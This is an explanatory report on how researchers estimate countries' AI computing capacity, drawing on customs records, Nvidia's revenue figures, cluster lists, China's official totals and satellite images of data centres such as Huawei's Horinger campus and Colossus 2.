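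Researchers sometimes have records from only one side of a trade. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and does not report to the UN trade database, which most international comparisons use. Researchers therefore have to use Taiwan's own statistics, as the Federal Reserve staff did, or its trading partners' records.

A large gap that remains after these corrections can point to hidden trade. For instance, Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

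### Epoch AI's national shares

The most complete attempt to place chips this way is the AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because a chip that China makes and installs at home never passes through customs. Its main results cover AI computing capacity since 2022:

| Place | Share of capacity |
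|---|---|
| United States | 72% |
| China, including chips made there | about 10% |
| All other countries together | about 18% |

The last row is the total minus the first two rows. The United States thus has about seven times as much of this capacity as China and four times as much as all the remaining countries combined.

The American share is growing. According to 何, the United States received 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. If vendors sold about 20 million H100e up to the end of 2025 and about 13 million more in the next six months, the two percentages imply that the American share was around 68% at the end of 2025. This result is rough because the 13 million is extrapolated from earlier growth. 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 75% for the same date, but that estimate was for "frontier" capacity and may have covered a narrower set of chips.

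China does better in a simple count of chips, with about 18% of the world total. Combining this with its 10% of capacity shows that the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51

何 attributes the difference to China's dependence on slower models and to export controls.

An estimate of China's chip capacity based on imports alone would miss its large domestic production. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 was worth nearly 700,000 H100e. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100e through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, of which Huawei's chips would make up another third.

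These figures also help in judging whether the explorer counts smuggled chips. Epoch AI's short description of it mentions customs and production data but not smuggling. Customs data can include smuggled chips if Chinese officials record their arrival, as they seem to have done with many of the servers from Malaysia. In the exporter's records, the same chips appear to have stayed in Malaysia.

With smuggled chips included, China's total of 2 million H100e would be about 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Without them, its share would be less than 7%. The explorer's figure of about 10% is closer to the share that includes smuggled chips. This is indirect evidence that the explorer counts them, since it also covers part of 2026 and Epoch AI may have used different inputs for the two estimates.

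Uncertainty about smuggling affects China's share much more than the American lead over the rest of the world. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The world total is roughly 33 million by mid-2026, so adding or removing that many chips would change China's share by 1 to 5 percentage points. Five points would be half of China's share but only a small fraction of the American share.

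### Raw import values give a smaller US lead

The Federal Reserve figures are made without such adjustments. They give the value of imports under the three computer codes and don't convert it into chips. In the table below, values are in billions of dollars, and the increase is imports from January to July 2025 minus seven times the 2022 monthly average. Subtracting the 2022 level is a crude way to remove ordinary computers, because it assumes that trade in them hasn't changed since.

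| Importer | Imports, Jan–Jul 2025 | Share | Increase over 2022 | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 130 | 40% | 82 | 52% |
| China and Hong Kong | 80 | 25% | 42 | 26% |
| European Union | 26 | 8% | 9 | 6% |
| Mexico | 21 | 6% | 11 | 7% |
| Others | 65 | 20% | 15 | 9% |

The United States leads China and Hong Kong by only 1.6 to 1 in total imports and 2 to 1 in the increase, compared with about 7 to 1 in Epoch AI's data. The periods differ, but this difference can't explain most of the gap.

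Chip models probably matter most. As the earlier table shows, a billion dollars of B200 servers contains about five times as many H100e as a billion dollars of H20 servers. If the American increase were all B200 servers and the Chinese increase all H20 servers, the American lead would rise from 2:1 to about 10:1. The real mix was less extreme, and counting chips made in China would lower the ratio further.

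Transit trade also distorts the shares. Much of what Mexico imports goes on to the United States. Treating Mexico as purely an assembly stop and excluding it would raise the American share of the increase from 52% to about 55%. China also imports computer parts for machines it exports, which makes its share of import value larger than its share of installed hardware.

A sudden rise in imports can be hard to interpret. In March 2025, imports into China and Hong Kong reached $18.7 billion, about $8 billion above the average of February and April. Companies may have been stocking up on H20s before the US government blocked them in April, but that would not explain the full rise, even if every H20 Nvidia sold that quarter had arrived in March. Those sales came to $4.6 billion, or about $6.3 billion including the rest of the servers. Some goods may have been counted twice, on entering Hong Kong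 and again on entering the mainland, and others may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Why Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor substitute

Nvidia's accounts divide its revenue by country, but for years the company assigned revenue to the place where it billed the customer, which was not necessarily where the chips went. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, or nearly $24 billion. Some commentators took this large share as a sign that chips were passing through Singapore to China.

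According to the same report, less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped to Singapore. Customers used offices there for invoicing, but Nvidia almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Treating the billing location as the destination would therefore have overstated Singapore's share at least ninefold. In August 2025, Nvidia said that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for US-based customers.

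The chips were not necessarily in the United States, because American companies also build data centres abroad. Later in its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia began to report revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. This moved the American companies' purchases out of Singapore but created a new mismatch. Nvidia now counts chips that an American cloud company installs in Malaysia as American revenue, and chips that a Taiwanese server maker buys as Taiwanese revenue even if the finished servers go to Texas.

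Companies elsewhere in the AI industry also operate outside the countries where they are headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are active in nine of them, but activity on Swiss territory covers only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with its companies active in one element and activity on its territory covering four.

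Counting chips by owner and by location can give similar percentages even though the two counts don't cover all the same chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, almost the same as the 72% that customs records place in the United States. But the 71% includes chips that these companies keep abroad and excludes chips that other owners, such as xAI, keep in the United States.

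## Lists of computing clusters and official national totals

Customs records show which countries AI chips enter, but not which machines they end up in. Researchers can also estimate capacity by listing the large clusters that owners or journalists have publicly described. Some governments publish a national total. China's total is far larger than the capacity in any list of its clusters, but officials have not explained how they calculate it.

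### How researchers build a cluster list

The main open list is Pilz and colleagues' dataset, which Epoch AI hosted. A machine qualifies if it uses AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI cluster when it started running. The threshold therefore rises over time. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 but had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the leader was Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis.

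Pilz and colleagues found many of the clusters through web searches. A program searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the clusters mentioned on each page, and removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The researchers then looked up each candidate's chips, owner, location and starting date. They also used older lists, benchmark results and reports about trained models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

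The full dataset has 825 entries, but the country shares use only 470 of them:

| | Entries |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | 825 |
| Outside the definition, mostly too small | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Possibly spread over several sites | −36 |
| Too uncertain | −15 |
| Planned but not yet running | −113 |
| Used for the country shares | 470 |

The paper's headline figure of 500 clusters counts those from 2019 onwards, before the researchers removed duplicates and planned systems.

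Some of the remaining entries involve guesswork, because owners often advertise clusters of "up to" a certain size. In November 2024 Oracle offered a cluster of up to 65,536 H200s. Epoch AI lists it as existing, but notes that Oracle may only have been advertising how large a cluster it could build. This entry accounts for nearly 8% of the American total.

### Are the country shares representative?

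The United States has about 75% of the 16-bit computing capacity on the list, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Pilz and colleagues consider these shares broadly representative, although the list covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity. The shares would be representative if coverage were about the same everywhere. If coverage were 10% in one country and 20% in the other, the American lead over China, 4.8 to 1 on the list, could be as low as 2.4 to 1 or as high as 9.6 to 1.

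Coverage varies much more between chip models. The next table compares the number of each chip on the list with rough public estimates of total production by the end of 2024. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Chip | Estimated production | On the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
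| A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | more than 4 million | 95,000 | about 2% |
| A800 and H800 | more than 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% or less |
| H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |

The two largest gaps are Google's TPUs, which are probably mostly in the United States, and China's H20s. Four million TPUs at the speed of the v5e, a common older model, would add about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to the American total of 9.1 × 10²⁰. A million H20s would add 1.5 × 10²⁰ to the Chinese total of 1.9 × 10²⁰. With both included, the American total would be about five times the Chinese total, almost the same ratio as without them.

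The shares may therefore be roughly right, but mainly because two large omissions happen to cancel out. The calculation is rough because some H20s are probably on the list already, in Chinese clusters whose owners announced a total speed without naming the chips, and because the TPU figure assumes that Google made as many in 2024 as in 2023.

The customs-based shares are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. They support the American figure better than the Chinese one, but they cover a longer period and measure capacity in H100e instead of 16-bit speed.

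Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. The list includes 43% of Meta's H100s, about 3% of the similar chips owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and none of Apple's. Trends over time can also be misleading. Chinese capacity on the list grew 3.5-fold in 2024, but only 1.7-fold according to the market research firm IDC, whose national total Pilz and colleagues used as a check. The list grew faster because its coverage doubled, from 10% to 20% of IDC's total. China's share of the list peaked at about 40% in early 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether the peak was real.

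Outsiders cannot check the Chinese entries because the public version leaves out their names and sources. Pilz and colleagues withheld them because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had disappeared or begun serving malware. The public version also rounds Chinese figures to one significant digit, which can change a cluster's size by up to a third.

Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and refers readers to its Frontier Data Centers database, which tracks individual sites with the help of satellite images. Epoch AI doesn't give a reason in its notice, but it is probably that a list of announcements misses clusters that companies don't disclose, while satellite images can show large data centers whether or not they have been announced.

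### How planned sites put the Emirates in second place

A widely repeated ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, used 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset. It put the United States first with 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million, and China seventh with 400,000. The Emirates' figure alone is higher than the roughly 20 million H100e that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

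The ranking's figures for the United Arab Emirates can't all be right. It lists about 188,000 chips there, and each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to reach the computing power it reports. Nvidia's Rubin, which was not yet on sale, is about as fast as nine.

Six of the eight Emirati clusters make up almost all of the total. The table combines the three smallest of the six, which the Emirati company G42 planned with Microsoft. Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre programme.

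| Entry in Epoch AI's list | Expected | Power (MW) | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, phase 2 | 2030 | 5,000 | – | 20.2 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2029 | 1,000 | – | 2.5 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 2026 | 200 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Three G42 and Microsoft sites | 2025 or no date | 160 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Total | | 6,360 | 185,000 | 23.1 million |

Epoch AI marked all six sites as planned, so TRG Datacenters counted unbuilt sites as existing capacity. The total number of chips looks so low because the two largest entries have no chip count. Epoch AI had estimated their speed very roughly, from the announced power and the expected year of completion.

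The ranking also counts some planned capacity more than once. The 5,000 MW campus includes the 1,000 MW Stargate cluster, which includes the first 200 MW, but the ranking adds all three to its total.

The same mistake inflated other countries' totals. Half of the American figure comes from a single rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI rated as unlikely, and one planned site makes up nearly all of South Korea's 5.1 million H100e. The American clusters on the list that were already operating totalled only 850,000 H100e in March 2025. China ranked low because the list includes few large Chinese plans.

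### Why TOP500 misses most AI clusters

Researchers who study supercomputers have long relied on TOP500, a ranking that began in 1993. It orders machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a test called LINPACK. AI models use much shorter numbers, so the scores are a poor measure of AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle, which has 14,400 H100s, scores only 1.3 times as high as Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, but it is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

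A bigger problem is that owners choose whether to take part. Running the test interrupts a cluster's paying work, and competitors can learn the cluster's size from a published score. According to Pilz and colleagues, Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and US sanctions.

The US government's El Capitan took first place in November 2024 with a score of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The first 100,000 chips of Colossus were already running by then. At Eagle's score per chip, they would have scored about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than twice El Capitan's score.

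The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's TOP500 total with the 1,882 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that its government reported for March 2026, and cites experts who see the gap as a sign of hidden computing capacity. But the two totals measure different things. Eagle's rated 16-bit speed is about 25 times its score on LINPACK, the measure TOP500 uses. If Chinese AI chips have a similar ratio, the gap shrinks from 6,000-fold to about 240-fold. Most of the remaining gap is probably ordinary AI clusters that nobody submitted to TOP500.

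TOP500 is still useful for finding out what is inside the machines it lists. It gives Germany's JUPITER 4,801,344 processor cores in total, with 3,106,752 in the GPUs, which leaves 1,694,592 in the ordinary processors. Each ordinary processor has 72 cores and is paired with one GPU, so JUPITER has 23,536 GPUs.

### China's official total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a total for "intelligent computing", which means computing on AI chips rather than ordinary servers. It uses EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A vice-minister put the total at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives:

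788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 797,000 H100s

The table converts the later figures in the same way.

| Date | EFLOPS | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

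The latest total comes from *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026). It also reports growth of 146% in a year, from which the September 2025 figure is calculated. The December figure comes from *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), and the March figure from *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026).

Xinhua (2026) describes the June 2026 total of 2,185 as 16-bit and 177% higher than a year earlier. The 2025 figure of 788 must also be 16-bit, since 2,185 is 177% more than 788. Zhou and Zhao do not give a number format for the September 2026 total, but it fits the trend.

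The 2030 target is from the Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). Reaching it would take growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, much slower than recent growth in China or worldwide. The target is about equal to the capacity vendors sold worldwide in 2025.

### What the Chinese total may include

The ministry's September total has no breakdown by chip model, owner or age. It could include old chips, or new ones that are seldom used. Owners may also have reported sparse speeds instead of dense ones. Because the total counts computing in China, it probably excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad.

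Official bodies also disagree with one another. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the director of the National Institute of Data Development, who put the total for June 2026 at 2,400 EFLOPS. This is 10% above the ministry's figure, a difference equivalent to about 217,000 H100s. He said the total had grown 50.9% since the end of 2025, which implies that it was then 1,590 EFLOPS, the same as the ministry's figure, so the two diverged within six months.

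Officials directly monitor only part of this capacity. CGTN (2026) reports that a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing had connected 1,370 of the 1,880 EFLOPS total. The figure for the remaining 27% presumably comes from reports by owners or local governments.

The rise at the end of 2025 is hard to explain with new chips alone. The total grew by 536 EFLOPS in three months, the equivalent of about 540,000 H100s, while Huawei sold the equivalent of about 132,000 that quarter. Chips from other Chinese designers, smuggled chips and Nvidia chips bought earlier could account for part of the difference, but some of it probably came from counting clusters already running. The December figure is from the National Data Administration, which may use a different method, although the ministry's plan for 2030 starts from the same number.

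Even so, the official total is close to an estimate based on chips. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.6 million to 2.9 million depending on how many chips were smuggled. The official total of 1.6 million H100s is at the bottom of that range, since the two units are nearly equal for most chips. It may be lower than the 2 million estimate because some chips were not yet installed, or because owners did not report smuggled ones.

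The official figures may also explain why a cluster list includes so little of China's capacity. Gao reports that the country had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. With exactly 10,000 chips each, they would make up only about a quarter of the national total, even if every chip were an H100. Much of the rest may be in clusters below Pilz and colleagues' size threshold, unless many of the 42 have far more than 10,000 chips.

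Provincial totals need care too, because some combine AI chips with ordinary servers. Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai, had 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 was intelligent computing, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Using the full total would overstate its AI capacity by 35%.

### Converting a public fleet into H100e

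Public research machines are easier to count, because their operators usually publish the chip model and the number of chips. The table uses the counts in Epoch AI's list for three machines from EuroHPC, a European public partnership for supercomputing, and two from the US Department of Energy.

| Machine | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 23,500 |
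| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 4,400 |
| Three European machines | 41,840 | 0.77 | 32,400 |
| El Capitan (US) | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 44,000 |
| Frontier (US) | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 7,300 |
| Two American machines | 82,176 | 0.62 | 51,300 |

The GH200 combines an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor, so it counts as one H100. Leonardo has three times as many chips as MareNostrum 5 but slightly less capacity. The American machines have nearly twice as many chips as the European ones but only 1.6 times the capacity, because Frontier's chips predate the H100.

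Frontier's value also depends on the number format. Its chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it counts as 7,300 H100e at 8 bits but would equal about 14,600 H100s at 16 bits. Measured at 16 bits, the two American clusters would have 1.8 times the capacity of the three European ones.

The European Union also plans five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100-class chips. Each would have about three times the combined capacity of the three European machines.

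### Public clusters compared with GDP

In *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) listed about 80 public clusters that academics and other researchers can generally apply to use. He added up the 16-bit speeds of each country's clusters and plotted the totals against GDP.

Richer countries tend to have more public computing, and most lie near a single trend line. Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States have unusually large amounts for their GDP and seem to follow a higher line. Raffel attributes this to a single machine in each of the four European countries, such as Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. The pattern looks similar when he measures computing by number of GPUs or their total memory instead of speed.

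A single purchase can therefore change a country's position. Canada lies on the main line, but it has set aside C$980 million for public computing. Raffel assumes a system cost of about C$100,000 per B200, so the budget would buy around 10,000 of them. They would add 22.5 EFLOPS, almost as much as JUPITER has, and move Canada to the higher line. South Korea says it is installing 50,000 GPUs for its public sector.

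Raffel compiled his data through web searches, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini, and warns that he may have missed some clusters. He learned of Epoch AI's list only afterwards and found that the two mostly overlap. The overlap is some evidence that the lists cover the large public machines well, though both depend on public announcements.

His comparison is a better guide to what a country offers its researchers than to its total capacity. Companies owned about 80% of the capacity on Pilz and colleagues' list in 2025, up from about 40% in 2019. El Capitan, the largest public machine they found, has only 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

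## Estimating data centre capacity from satellite images and power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and most large AI data centres release it through fans and cooling towers that are visible from above. Analysts can therefore use satellite images to estimate a site's capacity even if its owner has announced nothing. Epoch AI does this for its database of AI data centres, which it estimates covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026 (90% interval 30 to 79%). Pilz and colleagues' list of announced clusters covered 10 to 20%.

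### From cooling equipment to chips

Researchers usually hear of a site from news reports, permits or company statements and then look for it in satellite images. A warehouse can have the same shape as a data centre, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features: large cooling units on or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The estimate then takes four steps:

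1. Estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, from its type, its size and the number of fans. Epoch AI worked out these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
2. Convert the heat into IT power, allowing for the heat that comes from power supplies and lighting.
3. Divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network.
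4. Multiply the number of chips by their H100e.

The formulas for the second and third steps are:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and network)

For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI sets the second overhead at 1.74, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power.

| Step | Main assumption | Typical error |
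|---|---|---|
| Equipment to heat | The analyst has recognised the type of cooling, and it runs under standard conditions | Up to twofold in theory, smaller in tests |
| Heat to IT power | Other equipment produces a fixed share of the heat | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, including the first step |
| IT power to chips | The racks are full, and the chip model is the one the owner was buying at the time | About 2.5-fold in H100e if the analyst mistakes Huawei's 910C for Nvidia's Blackwell |
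| Chips to H100e | The rated speed is correct | About 7% for the 910C, which Epoch AI rates at 0.76 or 0.81 H100e in different works |

The third step involves the most guesswork because the chips are indoors. Epoch AI usually infers the model from its estimates of what each company was buying, and assumes that chips start working about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, for example, it assumes the chips are B200s. If a company discloses the number and model of its chips, Epoch AI can calculate both power and H100e from them, which is more reliable than using the cooling equipment.

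### Tests against known figures

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its model was almost exactly right for both. One was a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's results with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of those reference values. The errors were larger at first, but Epoch AI then adjusted the model, partly to fit the same values, so the remaining errors probably understate the model's error at a new site.

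Estimates for Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis, Tennessee, can be compared with company figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that in June 2026 the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and its gas turbines about 900 MW. The figures in SpaceX's stock-market filing imply 946 MW, so the cooling estimate was about 10% too low. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for the site, which is 37% more than 946 MW of computing equipment would need and leaves power for cooling and other uses.

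The range can be much wider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the older Colossus 1 gave 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite images, so the report is not fully independent. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources for the power of each building, including cooling, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

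The worst published error came from confusing two types of cooling. Epoch AI first mistook the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and estimated 1.5 GW. It rejected the estimate as unrealistic for a building of that size, though an equally wrong but plausible figure would have been harder to catch. Epoch later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers.

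Satellite images can show whether a building exists. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from 18 days earlier. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase". An analyst who relied on the first opening date would have counted 100 MW more than a year too early.

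### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images and public documents. They know of only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, one in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu.

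The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed they hold ordinary servers, which produce much less heat than AI servers. They counted only four buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling equipment on these four could support 286 MW of IT power.

Three of the four appear to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of each from these signs:

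- Building 1 looked complete in June 2025, and some of its cooling fans had coloured ghosts in the image. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves a copy in each colour. In March 2026 there was also water vapour above its towers.
- Building 4 had cooling towers in March 2026, but there was no vapour and a crane still stood over the building. By May the crane had gone, the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.
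- Building 5 was complete by August 2026, with moving fans.

Building 2 has shown no such signs. The local government announced in September 2026 that the building had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI estimates that it will open in late December, assuming the servers take three more months to install.

A finished building can still have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%. This is the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that includes the campus. The table reconstructs the calculation from Epoch AI's running totals, and its sums can be off by one because of rounding.

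| Building | Running by | IT power if full (MW) | IT power in use (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 56 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 60 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 110 | 83 | 40,000 |
| Three running buildings | | 225 | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (expected) | 61 | 46 | 23,000 |
| All four | | 286 | 216 | 104,000 |

To find out which chips the buildings hold, Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei had sold by about four months before each one opened, the time they allow between sale and use. They concluded that Building 1 has a mix of 910Cs and older 910Bs, and that the others have only 910Cs. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in the three running buildings, or 1,500 watts of IT power per chip:

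170 million watts ÷ 113,000 chips ≈ 1,500 watts

Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 384-chip supernode draws 550 kilowatts, which provides a check on this figure. That is about 1,430 watts per chip, or 1,630 with the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment. At that rate, 170 MW would run about 104,000 910Cs, equal to 79,000 H100e.

The conversion of Epoch AI's own chip counts is also easy to repeat:

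(105,000 × 0.76) + (8,000 × 0.32) ≈ 82,000 H100e

Rounding probably explains most of the small difference from the published 81,000. The 90% interval is much wider, from 36,000 to 141,000.

The occupancy rate is one of the weaker inputs because it is an average for the whole area, not for Huawei's buildings. The three buildings would have about 54,000 H100e if half of Huawei's racks were in use, and about 107,000 if all were. Cottier and Bye also treat all 170 MW as AI computing. Huawei's documents describe servers for large AI models at the campus, but the campus probably has other users too.

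The Horinger estimate is consistent with sales figures. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and the estimate would put about 12% of them at Horinger. This rules out a campus many times larger than estimated, but not one half as large as estimated.

Published power figures for the campus can differ without contradicting one another. The campus has 170 MW of IT power in use and 286 MW of capacity in four buildings. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads brings the 170 MW to about 240 MW. Epoch AI also projects 351 MW of IT power for early 2028, when it expects a fifth AI building, Building 6 in the South zone, to open. Dividing the wrong figure by 1,500 watts could more than double the estimated number of chips.

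### Colossus 2 and the power behind each H100e

Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity. SpaceX's filing lists three groups of Nvidia processors there:

| Group | Processors | Server power (MW) | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 110,000 | 210 | 239 | 278,000 |
| First GB300 group | 110,000 | 220 | 251 | 278,000 |
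| Second GB300 group | 220,000 | 400 | 456 | 556,000 |
| Total | 440,000 | 830 | 946 | 1,112,000 |

Epoch AI multiplied the server power by 1.14 to get IT power and counted each processor as about 2.5 H100e. Sharing 210 MW among 110,000 processors gives each about 1,900 watts, which is too little for two B200 chips and the rest of their server. "GB200" therefore probably doesn't refer here to the module with two B200s, a reading that would double the count.

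With these figures, Horinger compares as follows:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 relative to Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100e | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| Watts per chip | 1,500 | 2,150 | 1.4 |
| Watts per H100e | 2,100 | 850 | 0.4 |

Horinger has 26% as many chips as Colossus 2 and 18% of its power, but only 7% of its capacity, so each H100e at Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found a similar ratio, 2.6, between Huawei's 910C system and Nvidia's GB200 rack. This agreement does not confirm the Horinger estimate, because Epoch AI had to assume the 910C's power use to calculate how many chips the campus holds.

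By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, which lowers Horinger's share from 7% to 5.5%. Building 2 would bring it back to about 7%. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so comparisons with the largest site need to date the figures for both sites.

Power per H100e also varies among American sites. The table includes figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

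| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power (MW) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 2,100 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 276,000 | 340 | 1,230 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e to v7 | 199,000 | 237 | 1,190 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 850 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 83% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 55% of its computing capacity. In early November, when Colossus 2 was still at 946 MW, New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre by power but had less computing capacity than Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

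Newer chips usually need less power per H100e. Epoch AI projects that Google Omaha will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028, or about 440 watts each. At Horinger, power per H100e may rise instead. Building 6 should add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e, or roughly 3,600 watts each, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to fill it with 950DTs, which have a lower H100e rating than the 910C. An analyst who applied today's 2,100 watts per H100e to the new building would overestimate its capacity by about 70%.

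### What satellite images leave out

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they don't show the number or model of the chips, or the electricity used. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images don't show the inside of a finished building, but considers them good enough for broad estimates of capacity. It suggests that images taken during construction could sometimes show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, although the racks could stay empty.

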